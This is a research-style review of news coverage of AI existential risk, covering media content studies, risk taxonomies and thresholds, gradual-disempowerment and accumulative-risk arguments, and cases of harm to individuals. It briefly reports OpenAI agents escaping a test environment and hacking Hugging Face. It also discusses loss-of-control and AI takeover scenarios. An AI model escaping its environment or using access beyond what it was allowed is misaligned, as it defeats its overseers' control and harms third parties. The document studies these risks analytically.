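The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on the 1,060 summaries. For existential risk, the model found 36 of the 38 true cases, a recall of 0.95, and three quarters of its picks were correct, a precision of 0.75. The usual way to combine these is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which was 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

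The average F1 was only 0.60, with every category weighted equally, so poor results on a rare category lower it as much as poor results on a common one. GPT-4o did worst on summaries that describe no real harm. The researchers found 97 of these, and GPT-4o labelled about five correctly. It labelled the others as some kind of risk, which inflates the risk totals.

Allaham and colleagues reply that in most of the errors, the model chose a different but plausible category. They judged 14.6% of the summaries to be plainly misclassified. They reported only the categories with a recall of at least 0.7. That rule limits missed cases but not false positives, so the existential share is more likely to be too high than too low. If the error rates from this small test held for the whole set, the true figure would be closer to 6%.

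In the appendix's copy of the instructions to GPT-4o, the label "existential_threats" has the definition for ethical risks, which covers unequal access to AI and a lack of fairness. Since the model agreed so well with the researchers on this category, it probably applied the label based on its name rather than the definition. The mistake may also exist only in the appendix.

The six categories that the researchers dropped, which hold almost a third of all the summaries, are a bigger problem. One of them, "structure and power", covers the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, and GPT-4o found only about six of its 22 true cases. The others include failures of AI governance and the use of automated decisions in heavily regulated fields, such as law. Many of these are institutional harms, meaning damage to the bodies and practices that a society depends on. Other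 institutional harms, such as election interference and damage to the press, appear in the results as societal risks. So the study cannot show whether newspapers write more about extinction than about institutional harm as a whole. The hand-labelled sample has 38 summaries on existential risk and 22 on structure and power, which only hints that they do.

The existential category is also narrower than Bostrom's definition. An AI-assisted dictatorship would fall under societal risks even if permanent, and instructions for a biological weapon fall under content safety even if the weapon could kill everyone. The 7.2% mostly measures talk of human extinction and machines out of control.

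### Regions and political leanings

Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and from the Middle East, and in 6.7% of those from North America. It was rarest in Africa, where outlets wrote the most about societal risks (55.6%). Societal risks were the most common in every region, followed by legal risks. Content safety risks appeared in 15.6% of Middle Eastern articles, almost double the global share.

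The sample is narrower than its regional labels suggest. Israeli outlets published over 90% of the Middle Eastern articles, and British outlets published about two-thirds of the European ones. Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit during the period, which may have raised the European figure, but the study has no monthly breakdown that would test this. It includes only English-language articles, and none from Latin America.

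Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-wing mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Left-wing outlets mentioned environmental risk more often, in 2.4% of articles compared with 0.7% for right-wing outlets, which is a larger relative gap. Outlets at both ends of the scale mentioned nearly every kind of risk more often than those in the middle.

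Some of the most striking political differences come from very few articles. Right-wing outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, the highest share of any group in the study, and societal risks in 61.5%. Those percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13. The researchers don't report the total number of articles, but they say such outlets had only a marginal presence in the region.

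### The same risk in different words

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, looked at how American outlets word these risks. Its sample of 12,385 articles also covered Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The articles came from the same database and dates as before, so the two samples probably overlap a great deal. This time the team sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better at this, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled summaries.

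The better score doesn't produce a better estimate for existential risk, because none of the seven categories is specific to it. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots that work badly. That category appeared in 14% of the Australian articles and 21% of the Israeli ones, but those figures don't show how many of the articles mentioned extinction.

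Within this mixed category, an outlet's focus depended on its politics. Right-wing American outlets emphasised dangerous capabilities, writing about annihilating humankind and losing control of civilisation. Left-wing outlets emphasised unreliable products, for example describing ChatGPT as lacking "a real moral compass" and having guardrails that users can easily break.

Discrimination shows the same pattern. It appeared in 36.1% of the right-wing articles and 24.9% of the left-wing ones, but the two sides wrote about different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots trained on Wikipedia were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false face-recognition match. Each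 side also accused the other of misusing AI, either to "make AI woke" or to spread far-right propaganda.

Allaham and colleagues chose these examples by hand and did not count them, so the examples show that the difference exists but not how common it is. Some of the phrases may be GPT-4o's rather than the journalists', because the model summarised the harms instead of copying out sentences. The right-wing group also has only about 460 articles, and three websites published roughly three-quarters of them.

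One of the three is NewsBusters, which published Bonilla's attack on ABC and NBC. An article that mocks a warning about extinction still mentions extinction, and the method would probably count it, so the higher figure for right-wing outlets doesn't show that they took the danger more seriously.

### More warnings, and more risks to nobody in particular

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied wording more systematically. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Software then labelled the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In linguistics, where the term is narrower than "frame" in media research, a semantic frame is the kind of situation a word calls up and the roles in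 it. The verb "warn", for instance, calls up a warning, with somebody who gives it and a topic.

Warnings became three times as common after the release, relative to everything else in those sentences. Mentions of risk also grew, but unevenly. Wording that has to state what is in danger, as in "AI puts translators' jobs at risk", became 1.39 times as common, while wording that can leave this out, as in "AI poses serious risks", became 1.87 times as common. Ryazanov and colleagues infer that more of the risks discussed had no stated victim.

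The researchers also read 400 sentences about danger, 200 from before the release and 200 from after it. One reader judged AI the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's. Warnings of extinction probably belong in that group, though the study does not count them separately.

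Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the rise in negative coverage to specific, mundane abuses such as fraud. ChatGPT had made it easy to write a convincing scam email or cheat on a school exam, and journalists wrote more about these harms to particular people and schools.

The study period ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, and includes the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Those events gave reporters many warnings to quote, and they may explain part of an increase that the study's title attributes to ChatGPT. The researchers say they did not establish a cause. They also found more mentions of executives and political leaders after ChatGPT's release, and more quotation in general, which is consistent with journalists often relaying other people's alarm.

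### Is the coverage alarmist?

Findings about the amount and wording of coverage depend partly on whether a study examines headlines or whole articles. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, they found that the headlines were often sensationalised and tended to focus on warnings. The same article quotes Diakopoulos, who later co-wrote the 27-country count, on the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI. Roe and Perkins did not find a strong political divide among British outlets, whereas the six-country study found one among American outlets.

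Research on whole articles finds less alarming coverage. In a paper for the journal *Digital Journalism*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change, but this existential fear came up within stories about governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over power. The most common message was that AI is bound to transform society, although nobody knows in which direction, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability".

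Magalhães criticises the newspapers for treating AI as inevitable, not for frightening people. He argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the way those companies are introducing AI. Articles that predict doom and articles that promote AI can both treat it as inevitable, so measuring how frightening an article is would not detect the assumption.

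*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, also found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were those who made or sold it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports similar findings from several other studies, and says that coverage overall follows the industry's lead more than its critics'. It contrasts these studies with the work of independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented an "AI panic" in which journalists prioritize possible extinction and so divert attention from discrimination, inequality and environmental harm.

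Weiss-Blatt and the studies that found calmer coverage may both be right. Roe and Perkins looked only at headlines from some of the months with the most alarmed coverage on record, while the other researchers averaged across whole articles over much longer periods. On this evidence, it seems fair to call many headlines from the spring of 2023 alarmist, but not coverage up to 2024 as a whole.

### How a small share can dominate attention

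A count of articles gives the same weight to the day's lead story and to a paragraph at the bottom of a business column. It also doesn't show when the articles appeared. The roughly 1,180 existential articles in the 27-country study came from 157 outlets over 34 months, or seven to eight per outlet. If every outlet had published all of these articles in the same fortnight, readers would remember two weeks of news about extinction, but the share for the whole period would still be 7.2%. Total volume also matters. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, the number of articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 a month after it, so even a constant share would mean about six times as many articles on existential risk.

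These counts also do not measure how prominent the coverage is. The studies above cover only text from news websites, so they would not include the fact that American networks led their evening news with AI on 14 September 2026.

Headlines reach many people who never open the article. The *Wall Street Journal* reported Coxon's resignation under the headline "Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears", which The Daily Wire quoted as an example of hysteria. The news agency AFP published *Doomsday tech: could AI really kill us all?* (2026), and the Society of Environmental Journalists listed *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) on its website. All three headlines signal doubt, but only with quotation marks, a question mark or the word "possibly".

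The text under the third headline is an example of a warning in which AI is the only actor. One sentence reads, "It could launch a bioweapon attack, or a global drone war", and the passage also describes a nuclear bomb and the hoarding of the world's economic resources. No company, government or engineer appears in it. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had criticized the pause letter for the same omission.

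Reporters also switch between terms, as the experts do. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) states that leading researchers calculate the risk of human extinction, then gives odds of 10%, 20% or more for "AI catastrophe". A catastrophe need not kill everyone, so the two sentences may describe quite different estimates.

Not every dramatic event at an AI company sets off a burst of coverage like this. Fortune (2026) suggests that much of the public saw Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI as an internal company matter. In a television interview carried by the Oregon broadcaster OPB, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that support from a senior Anthropic scientist helped Coxon's story spread, when colleagues might have kept their distance. That sounds plausible, but it is one reporter's account of a story that his own newspaper broke.

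Nobody has yet measured how large the existential share became that month, and counts of more recent coverage measure other things. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found AI in about 10% of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026. Climate change appeared in about 2%, and the two together in about 0.05%. Only about one AI story in 200 therefore mentioned climate change, which suggests that environmental harm remained a marginal subject, although an article can discuss a data centre's water supply without mentioning climate change.

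The media-measurement firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025, but sorted them by company and person, not by kind of risk. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders and Amodei 4%. Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) continues the work with 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, and examines in detail military uses, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives. Its stated aims do not include comparing existential risk with other harms. The shares by kind of risk therefore all predate the wave of September 2026, which centred on Anthropic despite its 4% share in 2025.

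Judgements of the September coverage so far rest on impressions. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody on the planet. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains more mildly that the coverage did not give readers enough answers. Bode's accusation is easier to check, because a content analysis could count the articles that made this claim. The prominent reports do not seem to support the part about awareness. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Coxon feared systems that improve themselves and escape control, and a system could do both without being aware.

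## Where does existential risk end and institutional, economic or environmental harm begin?

No agreed line separates existential risk from the damage AI may do to institutions, economies or the environment. Allaham and colleagues put extinction and environmental damage in separate categories, which is reasonable for counting news articles, but one chain of events can begin in one category and end in another. If AI systems took over most paid work, the first effects would be economic, but some researchers argue that humans could eventually lose control over the future permanently. Where the line falls depends on whether people sort risks by topic, by cause, by the number of deaths or by whether humanity could recover.

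### Where the main schemes put loss of control

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the seven categories for the six-country news study, has no separate category for existential risk, even in its finer divisions. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled it from published lists in *The AI Risk Repository*, and the March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort each risk by its cause (a person or an AI system, on purpose or not, before or after release) and by the kind of harm, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Extinction could belong to the subdomain on weapons and mass harm, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, or on dangerous capabilities. A slow loss of control could also fall under "loss of human agency and autonomy", which shares a domain with over-reliance on chatbots. The project's public page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*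 (MIT AI Risk Initiative), lists job losses, concentration of power and the energy use of data centres under a single domain.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, and that they could not record each risk's likelihood, its severity, or its interactions with other risks. Since existential risk is defined by severity and permanence, readers cannot tell from this catalogue alone where it ends and other harms begin.

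The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by how the harm comes about. People may misuse a system, the system may malfunction, or its widespread use may disrupt society. The report counts both loss of control and chatbots' wrong answers as malfunctions, though they differ greatly in scale. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary that regaining control could be impossible, though some experts think the scenario is implausible.

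Jobs and human autonomy come under the report's third heading, "systemic risks". The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would cover the broader concerns. The omission of energy and water therefore reflects a division of labour and doesn't imply that they matter little. The panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), covers security, systems and the environment in a single chapter. Its summary discusses deepfake sexual abuse, displaced workers and the difficulty of controlling AI agents, and warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture".

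The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four "systemic risks" in their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include threats to democratic processes, economic security and the environment.

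| Risk | MIT repository | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Loss of control | AI system safety; a slow version may fall under human-computer interaction | Malfunctions | Companies must always assess it |
| Job losses | Socioeconomic and environmental | Systemic risks | Companies consider economic security |
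| Election manipulation | Misinformation, or malicious actors | Malicious use | Companies must always assess large-scale manipulation |
| Concentration of power | Socioeconomic and environmental | No section of its own | Companies consider it |
| Energy and water | Socioeconomic and environmental | Outside the 2026 scope | Companies consider the environment |

The meaning of "systemic" varies between these documents. The EU's code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, while the international report classes it as a malfunction and uses "systemic" for risks to jobs and autonomy. Slattery and colleagues call this the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, a term from psychology for using one name for different things or different names for one thing. A minister who promised to "prioritise systemic risks from AI" might mean rogue systems or unemployment.

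### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators need a firmer line than researchers do, because a company has to know when a duty applies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates the most advanced AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

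The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents did something like the third when they escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but such an escape meets California's threshold only if it could also cause the deaths, injuries or damage.

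New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that rewrote it on California's model and lowered the casualty threshold to California's figure of more than 50 people. The law takes effect in January 2027.

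These thresholds are far lower than those used in research on global catastrophes. Bostrom and Ćirković's suggested minimum of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure. A chemical attack on one train station could therefore count as catastrophic under California's law but fall far below the researchers' minimum. Neither state's definition mentions extinction or a loss of humanity's potential. A politician who describes these laws as protection against existential risk is describing a possible benefit, because the legal duty begins at much smaller harms.

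The required mechanism excludes many harms. A medical chatbot that gave fatally bad advice to 60 patients would exceed the death threshold, but it would probably fit none of the three kinds of behaviour, and 60 separate consultations would be hard to count as a single incident. Ten million layoffs would not count either, because a lost wage isn't damage to property. Nor would a stolen election or any amount of carbon dioxide from data centres. One practical argument for drawing the line here is that a developer can test whether its model helps someone make nerve gas, but can hardly test the model's contribution to the decline of democracy. The drawback is that the words "single incident" exclude any catastrophe that builds up gradually.

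The EU defines systemic risk by the reach of the most capable models and their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. This definition can include slow damage, but it also gives companies more discretion about what to look for. In practice, governance documents tend to omit slow damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a large collection of laws and policies against its 24 risk subdomains, and concentration of power and environmental harm were among the five covered by the fewest documents.

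### Many small failures and one large one

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the usual separation of social harms from existential risk is a mistake. Kasirzadeh says most writing on existential risk assumes a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper's example is Bostrom's illustration of a carelessly chosen goal, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. The danger comes from a single system that affects everything, and each computer it takes over makes it more capable, so its next success is easier.

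The *accumulative* hypothesis describes a different chain of causes:

1. Many different AI systems cause local damage, such as fraud in one country and layoffs in another.
2. The damage spreads through whatever is closely connected to it. Layoffs reduce tax income, for example, and faked news reports make voters distrust the government that has to respond.
3. These disruptions feed one another, and society becomes worse at repairing itself.
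4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off a collapse from which nobody recovers.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer believe official information, and they riot. Governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

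The story makes the causal chain easy to follow, but it is an awkward example of its thesis. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so a reader cannot tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of accumulated damage. A small trigger would have made the point better. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold between a serious social problem and an existential one lies. The hypothesis therefore gives people a reason to watch how harms combine but no way to tell how close they are to that threshold.

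### Losing control while the economy grows

Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 includes a power outage, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe in which the electricity stays on and the economy may even boom. This route doesn't require any AI system to seize power or even disobey anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second, which the researchers think is easier to overlook, is that these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them educated, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. That reason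 would weaken if machines did all that work. Oil states already give some idea of the result, since rulers who don't depend on their citizens' taxes have less need to listen to them.

Competition then pushes firms and countries to replace human decision-makers with AI. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to a firm whose AI systems decide faster, and a country that keeps human commanders worries about a rival that doesn't. The companies that profit can spend their money on lobbying and advertising, which turns economic influence into political and cultural influence. Fixing an economic problem can also create a political one. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens rely on the government for money when it no longer depends on them.

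Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today, but their share of economic and political influence falls towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them, which could plausibly end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they want.

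The case for calling humanity's loss of power to AI "existential" depends on that loss being permanent. Past regimes, however brutal, needed human soldiers who might refuse an order, and they tended to collapse if they could not meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and armies would remove the first limit, that automated production would remove the second, and that AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. For this to happen, AI systems would have to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, and large coalitions would have to fail to act while people still had some.

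Waiting for clear evidence of harm may not be safe. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. If that happened, good wage figures would be little reassurance. The researchers suggest tracking other measures too, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that people still create.

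### Does "existential" then cover everything?

The word "existential" could lose its meaning if it is applied too broadly. If deepfakes and layoffs are existential because they might weaken society, then corruption and bad schools might qualify too, and a minister would have no way to tell which problem threatens humanity's whole future. Swoboda and colleagues would avoid this by keeping "existential" for extinction.

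Kasirzadeh asks why a societal collapse would be an existential catastrophe, given that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation. Kasirzadeh's answer is that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can reach everyone, but not that the damage would last forever, because the economies and supply chains it disrupted started up again.

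A better answer distinguishes causes from outcomes. A biased hiring system is not an existential catastrophe, but research on existential risk should still consider whether such harms could contribute to one. Anyone who claims that they do has to show how. This is compatible with Kasirzadeh's view that not every social risk has existential implications. The 2040 story includes only social risks that could have a large effect on whole systems. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which drops the claim that recovery would be impossible. The weaker reading seems much easier to defend on present evidence.

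Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both accounts for a different reason. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", but history is full of strikes, protest movements and new laws that changed how people used a technology. Jedlička argues that they include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that corrects problems. Jedlička also suggests that fear of advanced AI might itself provoke a social upheaval, or "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

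This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path uses a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that people might fail, because each system they could use to resist would be under the same pressure. But Jedlička is right that neither account tests this against cases in which resistance worked. If opposition usually forces a change of course, gradual disempowerment is less likely to happen, and less likely to be permanent if it does. Opposition could also go badly, and Jedlička considers serious conflict a possible result.

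### Four cases on the border

Three questions help more than labels such as "economic" or "environmental" in deciding whether a harm is existential: whether it would reach everyone, whether people could ever reverse it, and how it would come about. Applied to four cases, these questions lead to different verdicts under different definitions of existential risk.

| Case | Extinction only | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | California's "catastrophic risk" |
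|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | No, unless people can no longer get food or energy | Only if people lose their influence for good | No |
| Collapse of trust in elections | No | Only if self-government ends worldwide and cannot return | No |
| Data-centre emissions and water use | No | No, at their present scale | No |
| One group's permanent seizure of power | No, because at least the rulers survive | Yes, if it is worldwide | Only if it involves a covered incident, such as a large cyberattack |

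**Mass unemployment.** Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of the tasks. The estimate is not a forecast of job losses. The evidence they had by February 2026 was mixed. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

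Unemployment is normally reversible. Earlier waves of automation caused hardship, but many workers' wages later rose strongly. To be different, AI would have to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, including the new tasks that usually appear when old ones go. Economists disagree about whether that will happen.

Whether job loss counts as an existential risk depends mostly on how it harms people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway from lost jobs to people being unable to afford basic survival needs, which a guaranteed income would block. A guaranteed income would not block the pathway Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people who lose their work also lose the power to strike or withhold taxes, and governments lose a reason to pay attention to them. Poverty on its own is an economic harm, however widespread.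 Unemployment becomes existential if people can never regain that leverage, and then only under the broad definition.

A collapse of trust in elections is an institutional harm, and it normally happens in one country at a time. If fabricated videos convince half the voters that a count was fraudulent, a court can examine the ballots, officials can hold the vote again, and a later government may repair the electoral system. None of this is guaranteed, but repair remains possible.

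Elections are also how a society corrects its other mistakes, so the loss of trust can make further harms harder to undo. In Kasirzadeh's story, distrust prevents a collective response to the blackout, though it doesn't cause the blackout. Distrust therefore contributes to a possible existential catastrophe without being one itself. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, voters might trust their elections completely while AI systems draft the laws, advise the politicians and run the administration. A survey of public trust would not detect that kind of disempowerment.

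Carbon dioxide emissions from data centres affect everyone, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere. Data centres' water use is a local problem, which can be serious for a dry town but makes no difference to people a few hundred miles away. Both can do lasting damage, since carbon dioxide warms the climate for centuries and a depleted aquifer may refill slowly or not at all.

Long-lasting damage still falls far short of ending humanity's prospects. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI adds to any existential risk from climate change, as do steelworks and aeroplanes, but emissions on this scale do not make AI an existential risk if climate change isn't one. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change,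 in which minor emissions add up to a major problem, but leaves environmental harm out of the 2040 story.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy in which AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. In such an economy, a data centre that takes a town's water would be an early, small example of people losing resources to those firms, and the harm could then count as part of an existential risk. At present, companies build data centres and governments license them, so people can still refuse them.

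Whether **one group's permanent seizure of power** counts as an existential risk depends almost entirely on the definition. If a small group used AI surveillance and automated weapons to take permanent control of the whole world, everyone would be affected, and the loss would be irreversible because the scenario assumes the control is permanent. This is existential under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it is a terrible political crime that belongs in some other category.

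The existential risk in this case also doesn't depend on loss of control. The AI systems might work perfectly and obey every instruction, because the problem is who gives the instructions. A company could solve misalignment completely and still build the tools for this catastrophe. Schemes that treat loss of control as the only route to permanent disempowerment would not cover this case.

Two of the assumptions, that the takeover is worldwide and that it is permanent, are doubtful in practice. A dictatorship in a single country can face pressure from outside, and it counts as local in Bostrom's grid. Automated police and armies might free a regime from needing people to carry out its orders, but rulers would still die and their allies would still quarrel.

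### Mapping what is damaged

In *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) identify 14 categories of risk and harm from large general-purpose models. They ask whether each affects individuals, society or the biosphere (the living world and the natural systems that support it), rather than drawing a line between existential risk and other harms. They propose this approach because they think the Bletchley summit and a parallel G7 process focused too much on technical safety and existential risk.

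The method works well for data centres. A new facility might raise a household's electricity bill, strain a region's grid and lower the level of a river. Someone who asks only whether the harm is to a person or to humanity will record the bill and perhaps the grid, but may leave out the river. Most definitions of existential risk concern humanity's survival and potential, so damage to other species counts mainly through its effect on people. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues consider such damage separately.

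The map is much less useful for judging how severe a harm is. A worldwide dictatorship and a biased welfare system both harm individuals and society, so they could appear in the same two columns. A government could use the map to check that it had not overlooked anyone or anything, but it would still have to ask whether people could recover from each harm.

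## How are harms to particular people reported and tied to claims about humanity?

Journalists who report on an injury to one person usually have a victim whom readers can picture, records of what the AI system did, and an accountable company or public office. They have none of these when they report on the risk of extinction. Many commentators therefore treat individual cases as evidence about AI's risk to humanity, though some cases are much better evidence than others.

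### How four kinds of case came to light

In 2012 the Dutch tax authority told Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, to repay years of childcare allowance, totaling over €100,000. Melissa Heikkilä reported her case in *Politico* in 2022. Leysner was one of tens of thousands of parents whom the authority wrongly treated as fraudsters, or made to repay whole allowances over small mistakes. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered the scandal. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

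Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then checked the high-scoring files without knowing why the model had picked them. But Amnesty dates the model to 2013, a year after Leysner's letter, so it cannot have caused the original demand. Accounts of the scandal as an AI disaster tend to leave out that a harsh repayment law and officials' own suspicions were ruining families before the software arrived.

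ProPublica's May 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the court risk score that Crawford and Calo later cited, began with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS rated her high risk. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted tools and already had convictions for armed robbery, but COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft and Borden had no new charges.

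One pair proves little, because a reporter could have chosen a pair that showed the opposite. ProPublica also analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people from the same county. The software had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

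Both statements can be true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 out of 100 in another. In both groups, the software flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who do not reoffend. In the second group it flags 30 people, 12 of them wrongly, which is only 17% of those who do not reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect score cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. ProPublica's finding was therefore sound, but whether it amounts to bias depends on which rates a court should want to be equal.

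The investigation also included a rare case of a judge saying on the record that the score had probably changed a defendant's sentence. After seeing Paul Zilly's COMPAS result, a Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal that would have given him a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length without the score.

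Families who sue over chatbots often have the chat records. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father blames ChatGPT. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December, the reporter Nisa Khan starts with a painting Mathias made and describes him as a peacemaker among his friends before turning to his chat records. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

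The case is still pending. It is one of 33 that Judge Ethan Schulman is coordinating in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free the company from the strict rules on defective products. In an earlier and better-known suit, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The parties settled without a verdict. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

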